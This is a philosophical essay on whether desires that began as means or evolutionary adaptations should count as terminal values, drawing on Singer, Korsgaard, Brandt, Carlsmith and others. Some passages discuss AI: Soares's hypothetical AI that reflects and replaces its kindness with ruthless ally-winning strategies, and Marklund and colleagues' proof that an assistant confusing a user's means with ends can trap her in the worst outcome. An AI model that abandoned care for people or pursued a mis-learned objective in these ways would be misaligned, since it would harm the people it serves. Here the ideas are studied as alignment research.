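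Singer sees this as reasoning overcoming first a preference for one's own group and then a demand for something in return. The 1790 decision fits this reading well, since the legislators appealed to a principle. The later steps are less clear, because a government that wants foreign investment has a good reason to let foreigners' children inherit even if it doesn't believe in brotherhood.

His other case is the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal's study of race in the United States, *An American Dilemma* (1944). Myrdal noticed that white Americans who defended racist practices had to argue with people who appealed to ideals they all claimed to share, such as the equality of human beings. Holding both the ideals and the practices became embarrassing. But Myrdal also mentioned that people were moving around more, talking to more outsiders and getting more education. These changes give people new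 acquaintances as well as new arguments.

The Finnish philosopher Edward Westermarck had already explained the widening circle with only a small role for reason. In his view, people's sympathies grew as their communities did, from villages to nations. Singer accepts that this happened, but thinks natural selection would have eliminated a feeling of kindness towards strangers, since it brings no benefit in return. He argues that selection can't easily eliminate the ability to reason, because it is useful for nearly everything else. This argument isn't very strong, because nations and worldwide communities are recent and selection may not have had time to eliminate such kindness.

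Moral circles have also narrowed. Jews gained equal civil rights throughout Germany in 1871, and the Nazi government took away their citizenship in 1935. By then Germans had lived through a lost war and an economic collapse, and their leaders told them that Jews were a danger to the nation, often comparing them to a disease. Buchanan and Powell would expect such conditions and propaganda to narrow people's concern. Germans hadn't become worse at reasoning, and people who believe that their neighbours threaten them can reason very competently in the service of hatred.

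### Discarding kindness instead of extending it

Reasoning can make values consistent by narrowing concern as well as by widening it, although Singer's escalator moves only toward wider concern. Suppose someone gives the life of a child drowning nearby a weight of 10 and the life of a child dying abroad a weight of 1, then decides that distance is irrelevant. They can remove the inconsistency by raising the second weight to 10, lowering the first to 1, or setting both to the same value in between. They will probably raise the distant child's weight if they are certain that the nearby child matters, but they might lower the nearby child's if they have come to see the urge to rescue as a reflex set off by the sight of a child in trouble.

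Nate Soares, who proposed replacing the enjoyment of scenery with a module, makes a similar argument about artificial intelligence in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). He is responding to the hope that an AI might pick up kindness during training, much as humans did through evolution. He thinks kindness spread in humans because kind people had more children, presumably by forming alliances more easily. A mind could get the same benefit in other ways, such as being reliably honest or letting others inspect its plans. Even minds that came to care about their partners could differ in how much they cared, how long their patience lasted and what they counted as cheating.

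Soares expects reflection to magnify such differences. An AI might be kind when it thinks about particular people, but recommend ruthless strategies when it thinks about game theory in the abstract. A human who noticed this conflict might decide to be kind in the abstract as well. The AI might instead decide that the game theory is correct and replace its kindness with something that wins allies just as well without treating their welfare as an end. Or it might notice that it is kind only to people it can see, and give up kindness altogether rather than extend it to everyone else.

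He points out that when people reflect, a faint feeling can override a much stronger one. Someone who greatly enjoys sneering at a rival group may feel a slight doubt about it and eventually stop. A mind that resolved its conflicts a little differently might feel that doubt about kindness instead, and eventually stop being kind.

Steven Byrnes, whose account of innate social rewards would make kindness partly inborn in humans, replied to Soares that he also wouldn't try to get a kind AI by imitating evolution. He noted that Soares's argument moves between evolution and what a mind learns during its own lifetime, and he thinks the second matters more. He thinks copying people's innate social drives exactly would almost certainly be a bad plan, but that researchers could adapt them for an AI if they understood how those drives work. But he strongly agreed that things could go wrong once an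 AI starts to reflect on its values.

Another commenter, who had reviewed much of the writing on shard theory, suggested that an AI that already cared about others for their own sake, and approved of caring, would try to avoid any change that would foreseeably remove that care. The difficult part would be getting it to that point before it rearranged its own values. A third asked what standard the AI would use. If its terminal values are changing, it is revising more than its means, and something has to determine which of several consistent sets of values it ends up with.

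Soares's AI removes its kindness because it regards kindness as a tool that it had mistaken for an end. That makes sense if the AI wants allies, as the example assumes. But a woman who loves her friends wants them to be well, so a device that won her the same number of allies would be no substitute, just as the module was no substitute for enjoying the view. She is not mistaken about what she wants. Soares's worry still applies to a mind whose kindness is shallow or limited to certain situations, as some human kindness may be.

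### Concern without a function

Suppose one of the students who read Rachels stops buying chicken because she now cares what happens to the birds. Her concern may come from the same capacity for sympathy that helped her ancestors raise their children. But it brings her no descendants, allies or favours, and she doesn't expect it to. If sympathy could motivate her only where it had once been useful, the argument could not have extended it to chickens.

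She might stop caring about chickens if she lost her job and began to feel that the world was against her. That would show that her concern depends on her circumstances, as Buchanan and Powell predict, but not that she had cared about the chickens as a means to something else.

A filter that removes values with an evolutionary function would keep her concern for chickens, just as it would keep the love of music if Pinker's account is right, because caring about chickens never helped her ancestors. It would remove her love of children, which did help them, even though her concern for chickens may have grown from it.

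## Should endorsement on reflection count instead of origin?

The student who gave up chicken could learn the whole history of her concern for birds and her concern for children, and still approve of both. On one influential view, a person should keep a desire if they would still approve of it after learning everything relevant, including where it came from. Philosophers call this approval reflective endorsement.

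On this view, a person can still consider a desire's origin and decide how much weight to give it. A filter by origin would apply whatever the person thought. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes Betty, who is passionate about a cause but would reject the feeling if she knew that it came from wanting to impress a friend. Schechter's jazz lover learns something similar about himself and may well go on listening. The filter would discard both desires, but the two people can reach different verdicts on reflection, because Betty wanted to support the cause on its merits, while the jazz lover only wanted good music.

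Or take Ruth, whose oldest friend, Nora, has had a severe stroke and will never be able to do anything for her again. Ruth visits every Sunday. Then she reads Trivers and learns that affection for friends probably spread because friends returned favours.

### Wanting to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an early account of what makes a desire a person's own in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Many animals want to do things, but humans also have second-order desires, which are desires about their desires, and they can want a particular desire to move them to act. One drug addict hates his craving and wants to act on a different desire. Another is glad of his craving. A third, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

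Ruth wants Nora to be comfortable, and she wants to be someone who acts on that desire. If reading Trivers doesn't change this second desire, her affection is fully her own. Frankfurt thought that how people came to identify with a desire doesn't affect whether they act on it freely.

A second-order desire is still only a desire, as the American philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975. In an example from Carlsmith, Harriet feels a sadistic wish for a colleague to fail, and wishes that she didn't. Most of us side with the second wish, but it doesn't have more authority just because it is about the first. A man who grew up ashamed of tenderness might wish that he didn't care about his friends, and we wouldn't side with that wish. If he needs a third-order desire to decide whether to trust the second-order one, he will then need a fourth to decide whether to trust the third.

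Frankfurt later answered that people identify wholeheartedly with some of these desires and not with others. Ruth is wholehearted if she has no wish to feel differently about Nora. This stops the regress. But Scanlon reread twenty-five years of Frankfurt's articles and noticed that their emphasis had moved from what makes a desire someone's own to an ideal of psychological health. Being at peace with a desire may be healthy without showing that the person should keep it.

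### What a friend can live with

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks approval should rest on reasons. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), she argues that an animal's attention is fixed on the world, so it simply acts on its desires. A person can step back from a desire and ask whether it is really a reason to act. In her view, a desire that survives this reflection counts as a reason.

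Learning where a motive came from can make us abandon it. The eighteenth-century writer Bernard Mandeville suggested, perhaps ironically, that politicians invented virtue to keep people in line. Korsgaard thinks few of us would stay committed to morality if we believed this, since nobody would give up what they most want for a politician's convenience. David Hume traced morality to sympathy instead. He thought we would morally approve of this origin, and that knowing it would strengthen our moral sense.

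Another of Korsgaard's cases seems at first to support the filter. A lawyer's rich client has died and left his money to medical research. Going through his papers, she finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could destroy this will without anyone knowing. She would disapprove of herself if she did, but she has read Hume and believes that people disapprove of injustice because unjust acts tend to undermine the system of justice. Destroying this will would not undermine it, so her disapproval seems baseless to her in this case, and she would get rid of it if she could.

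Trivers explains how people came to care about friends, but his explanation doesn't undermine any reason Ruth had for acting on her feeling for Nora. Ruth could reason as the lawyer does, that people care about friends because friends generally repay them, and that her feeling has no basis here because Nora never will. But the lawyer follows Hume in accepting that injustice is wrong because of its usual effects, so the explanation of her feeling is also her own reason for respecting it. Ruth never thought repayment made Nora worth visiting.

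According to Korsgaard, the lawyer can't stop there either, because she can still ask why usefulness should move her. Korsgaard thinks such questions end with a person's practical identity, the description under which they value themselves and find their life worth living. One of her examples is being someone's friend. People appeal to such an identity when they say "I couldn't live with myself if I did that".

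Korsgaard tests a motive by asking whether someone with the identity in question could make it a law to act on that motive. Ruth can adopt "I will visit Nora because she is my friend and she is lonely" as a law, but she can't adopt "I will visit Nora for as long as she is useful" and still think of herself as a friend.

People can also build their lives around terrible identities. Replying to Korsgaard, the philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and would despise himself for showing mercy. Korsgaard concedes that her argument to that point leaves an element of relativism. She tries to limit it by arguing that anyone who acts for reasons must value their own humanity, and therefore other people's too. If she is right, the Mafioso would reject his code if he reflected fully.

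### Values judged by other values

As Walden explains, Korsgaard believes that using practical reason at all commits us to specific duties, while Street denies that it commits us to much of anything. Street's alternative to realism is a form of constructivism, on which our reasons depend on what survives scrutiny and don't exist beforehand for us to discover.

Mitchell-Yellin (2015), in *Aligning with the Good*, illustrates endorsement on reflection with an invitation to a dance party. A man wants to dance and judges that this gives him a reason to go. If he also thinks that dancing is worthless, that judgement fails. But he can question his low opinion of dancing too, and if he drops it because of other things he values, the reason to go may survive. He can test any of his values, but only against others that he isn't questioning at that moment.

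Ruth's judgement that she has a reason to visit Nora does well on this test. It fits her loyalty, her forty years of memories, and her contempt for people who disappear when a friend falls ill. The opposing thought is that a feeling should stop wherever it no longer does what it evolved to do. Little else she values supports this, since she has never cared about spreading her genes.

Some very odd lives could pass the same test. *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism* (Schwartz and Velasco, 2018) discusses Street's example of Ann, who values counting blades of grass. Given that value, Ann has reason to do whatever counting requires. Someone who thought this pointless could persuade her only by appealing to something else she cares about. Street even accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula, who enjoyed torturing people and had no value that conflicted with it, would have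 reason to torture them. The rest of us would still have excellent reasons to stop him.

Street can add that hardly anyone is like Caligula, because people start from similar values, partly as a result of belonging to the same species and sharing its evolutionary history. Selection's influence on values, a serious problem for the realist, therefore helps explain why constructivists can expect people to agree as much as they do.

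Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, objects that some attitudes central to a person's outlook aren't value judgements. Parents love their children without thinking that strangers are mistaken not to. Mitchell-Yellin replies by distinguishing judging something valuable from valuing it, which also takes emotion and motivation. He thinks a life of meditation on a mountaintop is worthwhile but doesn't want to live one. Similarly, Ruth can think that thousands of stroke patients deserve company while valuing only Nora as a friend. A reflection procedure limited to values Ruth would urge on everybody would miss most of what she feels for Nora.

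### Repairing a ship at sea

A supporter of the filter could object that Ruth is testing her friendship against attitudes that probably evolved for much the same reason as the friendship did: her loyalty and her contempt for people who disappear. If origin makes the friendship doubtful, it makes these attitudes doubtful too. Korsgaard repeats an old joke about a child who is glad he doesn't like spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and he hates it. Ruth's approval of caring about Nora may seem no better founded.

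The usual answer is an image from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath. Sailors repairing their ship on the open sea can replace any plank, but they need other planks to stand on while they work, and they can't start again in dry dock. Francis Hutcheson made a similar point about morality in the eighteenth century. According to Korsgaard, he thought that we can judge our moral sense only by its own standards or from the standpoint of benevolence or self-interest.

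How good this answer is depends partly on what reflection is meant to achieve. It doesn't help the realists Street criticises, because they need reflection to reach truths that are independent of all our values. On Street's own view, reflection only has to test a person's values against one another.

The rule "discard whatever arose because it served something else" is itself a judgement about what to value, and it presumably appeals to people who like consistency or dislike waste. Those attitudes have been useful too. If they spread because they were useful, applying the rule to every value would discard the attitudes that made it appealing.

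A circular test can still be a real test if things sometimes fail it. Korsgaard reads Hume as saying that our understanding fails this test, because the more we reason about whether our reasoning is reliable, the less confident we become in any of its conclusions. Ruth might likewise find that she can't endorse her pleasure in a rival's embarrassment when she considers it calmly.

A more worrying problem is that some values pass the test of endorsement on reflection too easily. Carlsmith points out that someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing, since it led to more paperclips. If approval is all that matters, there is nothing wrong with this person's values.

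### Approving of what others did to you

Oppression can produce the same result more slowly. The fox in Aesop's fable can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster used the story as a model for people who stop wanting what they can't have. Psychologists and philosophers call the results adaptive preferences. Elster contrasts them with the preferences of someone who deliberately learns to like what is available. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because they were out of reach, without choosing to or noticing the change.

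In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women she met in a village near Mahbubnagar, in southern India. The village had no reliable supply of clean water. The women had known no other way of living, and before a government programme arrived, they apparently hadn't felt angry about their conditions or thought of themselves as malnourished.

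Defenders of endorsement can reply that these women lacked information. Once they learned what other people had and what they could ask for, they began demanding clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. On reflection, they were no longer content with what they had. But information won't always change a person's values. A woman who has learned from childhood that her brothers should eat first may learn about nutrition and still think it right that she goes without.

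Some philosophers conclude that a desire's history must count. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman asks whether a person would have resisted the way a desire developed if they had paid attention as it happened. The test is valid only if nothing was stopping them from reflecting and they weren't deceiving themselves.

A case in Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) seems to call for some such condition. Beth is a capable but easy-going philosopher whose dean wants her to work as hard as a driven colleague. Without Beth's knowledge, he has brainwashers replace her values with the colleague's. She wakes up devoted to philosophy, thinks it over and heartily approves. Mele holds that the colleague's devotion is her own but Beth's is not, even though they now have the same values. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess and change her values for herself, and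 left her with new ones she can't in practice give up.

These conditions are very different from a filter by origin because they depend on how a value took hold, not on whether it once served something else. Ruth's friendship meets them because selection gave her the capacity for affection without overriding plans she already had, and she had forty years in which she could have dropped Nora. The woman who took up Italian for a posting to Milan also meets them, although she began with an ulterior motive. By contrast, if brainwashers chose stamp-collecting at random and made someone love it, that love would fail Mele's condition even though it had never been a means to anything for the collector.

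Childhood is a harder case because small children have little ability to assess their values, so their parents have little to bypass, whether they teach a girl to love music or to eat last. Christman can ask whether she would have resisted, but a thorough upbringing may also have taught her to approve of upbringings like hers. He would then have to say that her upbringing had damaged her ability to reflect. It is difficult to say this about the lesson about eating last, and not the one about music, without already thinking that the lesson about eating last was bad.

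Nussbaum accepts that consequence. She relies mainly on a list of things everyone should be able to have, such as bodily health and education, rather than on what people approve of or how they came to approve of it. This could seem high-handed towards a woman who sincerely prefers to eat last. Nussbaum answers that her list is about opportunities, since someone with plenty of food can still choose to fast but someone who is starving cannot make that choice.

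### Which reflection?

Ruth might also reach different conclusions depending on how she reflects. Carlsmith describes Giovanni, who thinks that it is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. Any two of these views are consistent, but all three together are not. If Giovanni considered them one at a time and kept each one that was consistent with those he had already accepted, he would always reject whichever came last.

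Ruth's conclusion could also depend on the order in which she considers things. If she thinks about Nora first, she will reject the idea that a feeling should stop where its function stops. If she first accepts that idea in a seminar and then reads Trivers, she may decide that the Sunday visits are a mistake. She could avoid this by always giving up whichever view she is least sure of, but what she reads and does along the way can change how sure she is.

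Carlsmith imagines a novel that turns most of its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. The novel looks like brainwashing to him now, but after reading it he would call it an insight. Someone has to decide whether his better-informed self has read the novel before we can say which values that self would endorse.

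Full information doesn't settle whether this self's endorsement should count. Carlsmith supposes that a fully informed version of himself would need a brain the size of a galaxy. It might want to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, and be unable to explain why in terms he could follow. He would prefer a world of puppies playing in the grass. The fully informed version tells him that choosing that world would be a terrible mistake, and he can't tell whether it has seen something precious or its values have become alien to his.

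Carlsmith considers several ways of choosing the right procedure for reflection and finds problems with each. The facts alone don't determine how to weigh one value against another. A person's present attitudes could settle the choice, but these conflict and may be mistaken. Asking which procedure the person would choose after ideal reflection is circular, like using the best voting system to vote on which voting system is best. Anyone who proposes a more specific procedure, such as Richard Brandt's plan to confront desires repeatedly with vivid information, has to explain why that kind of reflection should be decisive.

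This matters less if most ways of reflecting lead to similar values. Carlsmith thinks hardly any plausible version of himself would want to spend his life eating bricks, so he can be fairly confident that doing so would be a mistake for him. Nearly every version of Ruth that has known Nora for forty years may still care about her, even if some would visit once a month. How far such agreement extends is an open question, and it may be much weaker for someone whose values already conflict.

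Carlsmith proposes to treat his possible selves as advisers when they disagree. A friend of his was distressed that the friend's own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith responded that the friend could refuse to follow that self. On this view, endorsing a value is partly a decision, and we still have to make it however much we know about what we would approve of under other conditions.

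Considering how friendship evolved might make Ruth more patient with acquaintances who have stopped visiting, since they may feel friendship less strongly than she does. It might also make her wonder whether she would have become so fond of Nora if Nora had been less generous in their twenties. She can admit that she probably wouldn't have and still visit on Sunday.

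## Where could the line be drawn, and what would each line keep?

Ruth still cares about Nora for Nora's own sake, and she approves of caring. A filter by origin would strike the friendship off her list of terminal values anyway. There are other ways to decide which desires belong on that list, and six rules cover most of the proposals:

1. Discard desires that evolved because they helped our ancestors reproduce.
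2. Discard desires that a person learned because their object led to something else the person wanted or found rewarding.
3. Discard only desires that still depend on a belief about what their object leads to.
4. Discard desires that would fade if the person kept vividly picturing the relevant facts.
5. Keep the desires that the person would endorse on reflection.
6. Draw no line.

Rules 1 and 2 both filter values by origin, but they can give opposite answers. Curiosity seems to be inborn and probably evolved because it was useful, so rule 1 discards it and rule 2 keeps it. Coins have existed for less than three thousand years, which gave selection little time to produce a love of them, but people easily learn to want them because they buy food. Rule 1 therefore keeps the desire for coins, and rule 2 discards it.

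### Would I still want this if it led to nothing else?

Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, imagines someone who has turned on a tap and enjoyed a cool drink so often that she now desires turning on taps for its own sake. He counts this desire as basic, meaning that no other desire motivates it. Another desire may have caused it, but he classifies it by whether it depends on her other desires and beliefs now.

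Rule 3 follows the same idea. Most people would stop wanting to turn on the tap if they learned the water was off, so the rule discards their desire but keeps hers. To apply the rule, a person can ask whether they would still want something if it no longer led to anything else. Psychologists tried something similar on rats when they spoiled the food that a light used to signal.

A man who wants a promotion can list what he thinks it would bring, such as a higher salary and his father's respect, and then imagine that it would bring none of them. If he then no longer wants it, he wanted it only as a means. He can repeat the test on his father's respect, and stop when he reaches something he would want anyway.

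He should imagine away only the consequences of a thing and keep what it consists of. Ruth's afternoons with Nora consist of sitting together and going over old stories. If she imagines these away along with any future favours, there is no visit left for her to want.

Enjoyment is harder to classify. Few people would go to a concert if they knew it would bore them. That may be because music is a means to pleasure, or because they want to enjoy music in particular. We could test this by offering a concertgoer an equally pleasant massage instead. If she feels she would be missing something, she wants more than the pleasure.

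Many desires are partly for the thing itself and partly for what it brings. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives a formula that separates the two parts:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every outcome x that o affects.

V(o) is how much a person values o overall, and r(o) is how much they value it for itself. Impact(o, x) is the difference the person believes o makes to how well things go with respect to x.

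The shop owner from earlier, who has lunch with her supplier, might value a discount at 10 and think she has a 50% chance of getting one if they have lunch and a 20% chance if they don't. The impact of lunch is then 0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 3. If she also values spending time with him at 4, lunch is worth 7 to her. After he retires, its impact on her prices is zero, but lunch is still worth 4. Under Rule 3, the 4 can be kept as a terminal value, while the other 3 changes with her beliefs.

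If he moves away and the burden of the drive is 6 for her, she will stop going, because 4 is less than 6. So giving something up when it stops being useful doesn't prove that a person wanted it only as a means.

People can also answer the question wrongly. Someone who tries to imagine money that buys nothing may still feel the security that money has always given him, and conclude that he loves money for itself. Others give the answer that makes them look good. A man who says he would give to charity even if nobody knew can learn more by checking what he has given anonymously. Life events such as retirement, illness and changes of fortune also test many desires, though people may keep acting out of habit for a while after a desire has gone.

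### When someone else has to guess

Observers have even less evidence, since they mostly see what people choose. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The choice alone doesn't show why she made it. If she prefers the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she eats them only for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

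Marklund and colleagues prove that an assistant that mistakes Alice's means for her ends can produce the worst possible result, rather than help her reach those ends. Their proof uses a model with three states, which we can picture as ordinary days, days of packing and days at the sea.

 

With made-up numbers, an ordinary day is worth 0 to Alice, a day of packing −1 and a day at the sea 100. On each ordinary day there is a 1% chance that a trip becomes possible and she can start packing. After a day of packing she can either leave for the sea or go on packing. After the sea, she returns to ordinary days.

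If Alice travels whenever she can, an average cycle has 100 ordinary days, one day of packing and one at the sea, so she gets 99/102, or about 0.97, a day.

Marklund and colleagues distinguish the reward of a state, which is what it is worth in itself, from its value, which includes what it leads to. Packing has a poor reward but a high value, since the sea comes next. In this example its value is about 97 more than that of an ordinary day, while a day at the sea is worth about 99 more. Now let the assistant's estimate of what Alice wants consist of 97% reward and 3% value. It gives a day of packing

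0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97 ≈ 1.9.

| What Alice does | Average per day by the assistant's estimate | Average per day for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Travels whenever she can | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Packs for ever | 1.9 | −1 |

An assistant that maximises its own estimate will keep Alice packing for ever, and no plan could be worse for her. An even smaller share of value is enough to cause this if the trips are good enough and the chances to take them are rare enough. The harm arises because Alice can pack every day but can rarely go to the sea.

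Programs can easily pick up such estimates. Developers often teach a program what people want by showing people pairs of short sequences of events and recording which they prefer. The usual method assumes that people judge only what happens in the sequence, but they may also consider what is likely to follow. Marklund and colleagues show that if people do this, and each comparison covers a single step, the program learns the value of each state instead of its reward. They point to a 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a program stayed at the top of a ladder instead of getting the key. Their proof covers only the three-state model, and they expect real mistakes to be less tidy than a fixed mixture of reward and value.

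People can misread themselves in the same way. Someone who saved carefully for thirty years to buy a boat might look back and conclude that he values saving for its own sake.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

A person can want something for its own sake and still misunderstand it. The American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for this in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), which he called "cognitive psychotherapy", although it doesn't require a therapist. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Nobody may sway them with prestige, rewards, punishments or value-laden language, and they may not use aids such as relaxation. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise.

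Brandt thought that people learn many of their desires by association and can unlearn them. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, describes three ways of doing so. A person can pair the thing with something unpleasant or stop pairing it with something pleasant. The third way, which Brandt considers the most important, is to notice how the thing differs from whatever first made it attractive or frightening. Someone once bitten by a dog, for example, might repeatedly picture how that dog differed from the placid spaniel next door.

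Brandt listed four mistaken ways of acquiring a desire or aversion, which Piper illustrates:

- **False beliefs.** A son wants to be a stockbroker because he thinks his parents want him to be financially secure, but they care more about whether he is happy.
- **Advertising or culture.** Someone dislikes the thought of a low-prestige job that they have never tried and might enjoy.
- **Untypical examples.** One bite leads a person to fear all dogs.
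- **Early deprivation.** Childhood poverty leaves someone with a drive to accumulate wealth.

Rule 3 would also discard the son's wish to be a stockbroker, because the wish depends on a belief about his parents. But a man who grew up poor may now want wealth regardless of what it leads to. His desire passes rule 3, though Brandt's procedure might still remove it.

Brandt saw that a test like this could remove far too much. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of Piper's book, quotes a passage in which he considers calling a desire irrational if reminders of how it arose could conceivably weaken it. This would make affection for one's mother irrational, along with, in his words, "virtually all learned likes and desires". To avoid this version of the emptying argument, he counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that the reminders would actually weaken it.

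Piper objects that this is no real distinction, because what would happen is still hypothetical. The objection seems too quick, because a hypothetical question can have a definite answer. For example, a spoonful of salt would dissolve in a glass of water, which is a different claim from saying that it conceivably could.

Piper's other, more serious doubt is that reflection may strengthen a desire. A rich man who thinks about his poor childhood may congratulate himself on how far he has come and want wealth even more. Brandt accepted that some desires are so firmly learned in childhood that no amount of reflection will remove them, and that his definition counts them as rational. Sennett points out that the definition also counts an alcoholic's craving as rational if the craving survives everything he knows about the damage. Love for one's mother and a craving for drink could both pass this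 test simply because they are hard to get rid of.

Desires can also fail the test for bad reasons. Hubin gives the example of a man who enjoys tripe but would lose his appetite if he kept picturing where it comes from. Similarly, a woman might no longer want to spend her life with her partner if she knew every thought he had ever had. Squeamishness could explain the first change and insecurity the second, and neither change seems to show that the original desire was a mistake. Hubin concludes that a desire should be judged by whether it should persist once the person is aware of the facts, not whether it would. Brandt can't easily adopt this standard, because he wanted to avoid value judgements.

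Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, questions whether the facts alone can settle which desires a person would keep. People have to represent facts in words or images, and different representations of the same facts can affect their desires differently. Ruth could think of Trivers's theory as "affection made our ancestors repay favours" or as "people are alive today because friends stood by one another". Neither sentence contains an obvious value judgement, but repeating the first every morning might weaken her affection for Nora, while repeating the second might strengthen it. Brandt would need some standard besides facts and logic to say which is the ideally vivid way to picture the facts. He could have Ruth use both descriptions, but the result might then depend on their order and on how often she repeated each.

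### Letting every goal bargain

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thinks the search for a line between means and ends is confused. He compares goals to genes. Plants have had the genes for chlorophyll for so long, and so many other genes depend on them, that we could describe everything else in a plant as a means of passing those genes on. This description makes some correct predictions, even though no gene is the purpose of the others. Some genes came first and are now hard to replace without breaking what came later.

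Ngo thinks human values grow in a similar way. A child starts with a few vague wants and finds strategies for satisfying them. Some strategies become goals, which need strategies of their own. We can describe which goals have power over which others and how easily a person could replace each one, instead of sorting them into means and ends.

He suggests that people handle conflicts between goals by looking for arrangements that serve several goals at once, which can include forming a new goal that captures the most important part of each. For example, a woman who wants to see her friends and learn about birds could start a birdwatching group, and she may come to care about the group itself.

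In an online discussion of Ngo's proposal, one critic compared goals to the staff of an organisation. The founders hire people to help them, and those people hire others. Usually the founders can dismiss anyone who stops being useful, but sometimes the staff end up running the organisation. For example, a small research charity might grow into a giant company that pursues profit and publicity. The critic suggested that the founders should press a button to prevent this if they had one and it had no downside.

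The founders' case is persuasive because the founders are still there and still want what they wanted at the start. Similarly, a man who joined a charity to help animals may be dismayed to notice that he now cares mostly about his rank in it, because he still cares about the animals. But an adult's earliest wants were for things like milk and warmth. Few adults would choose to make these their only ends again, because they now also want their friends to be well.

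Other participants doubted that strategies often become goals. Many people work at a job for years without coming to love it, and some people love an activity the first time they try it. One participant pointed out that we need the distinction between instrumental and terminal values to know which goals should change with our beliefs. For example, someone who eats spinach only for their health should no longer want to eat it if they stop believing it's healthy.

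Ngo can accept most of this, since a wish for spinach that disappears with one piece of news has very little power as a goal. In practice, his proposal and rule 3 give similar results in many cases. They differ more over a smoker's craving or a miser's greed. Rule 3 only classifies such a desire as terminal, while bargaining has to give it some share of the person's life, and it isn't clear why a strong craving should get a large share.

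### Six rules applied to five values

The table shows which values of a fairly typical adult each rule would probably keep or discard. The person could still pursue a discarded value as a means to something else.

| Rule | Friendship | Curiosity | Beauty | Fairness | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evolutionary function | Discard | Discard | Disputed | Disputed | Probably keep |
| 2. Learning history | Disputed | Keep | Keep in part | Disputed | Discard |
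| 3. Dependence on a belief | Keep | Keep | Keep | Depends on the person | Discard for most people |
| 4. Cognitive psychotherapy | Probably keep | Probably keep | Probably keep | Probably keep | Disputed |
| 5. Endorsement | Keep | Keep | Keep | Probably keep | Depends on the person |
| 6. No line | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |

Only the filters by origin pose a serious risk of excluding friendship. Whether rule 2 keeps friendship depends on whether Byrnes is right that a friend's happiness is innately rewarding. If he is, Ruth's affection for Nora need not have started with anything Nora did for her. The shop owner's friendship with her supplier is at risk of exclusion either way, because she first had lunch with him to get better prices.

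Rule 1 would keep or discard beauty depending on whether our tastes are adaptations or by-products. Rule 2 would keep a child's first delight in a thunderstorm but might discard a man's taste for jazz if he started listening to it to be different.

The filters by origin may keep one part of fairness and discard another. The comparison of children in seven societies suggests that selection produced the dislike of getting less than others, while upbringing produced the dislike of getting more. If so, rule 1 would discard the dislike of getting less and keep the dislike of getting more. Rule 2 might do the reverse, if children learn to dislike getting more because adults praise it. Under rule 3, a person can ask whether they would still divide money equally with a stranger if nobody could find out. Some people would, and others would discover that they had mainly wanted a good reputation.

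Most people would lose interest in money that bought nothing, so under rule 3 money is not one of their terminal values. It is one for Mill's miser, who may also endorse his love of money as thrift. For someone who grew up poor, Brandt's procedure would remove the love of money only if thinking about that childhood weakened it, and Piper doubts it would.

Rule 1 gives the strangest result. It discards Ruth's friendship with Nora, because affection for friends helped our ancestors, but keeps the miser's love of coins, because that love didn't help them. A supporter of the rule could discard the love of coins too, as a new form of an older desire for status or stored food, but would then have to discard a student's concern for chickens for the same reason.
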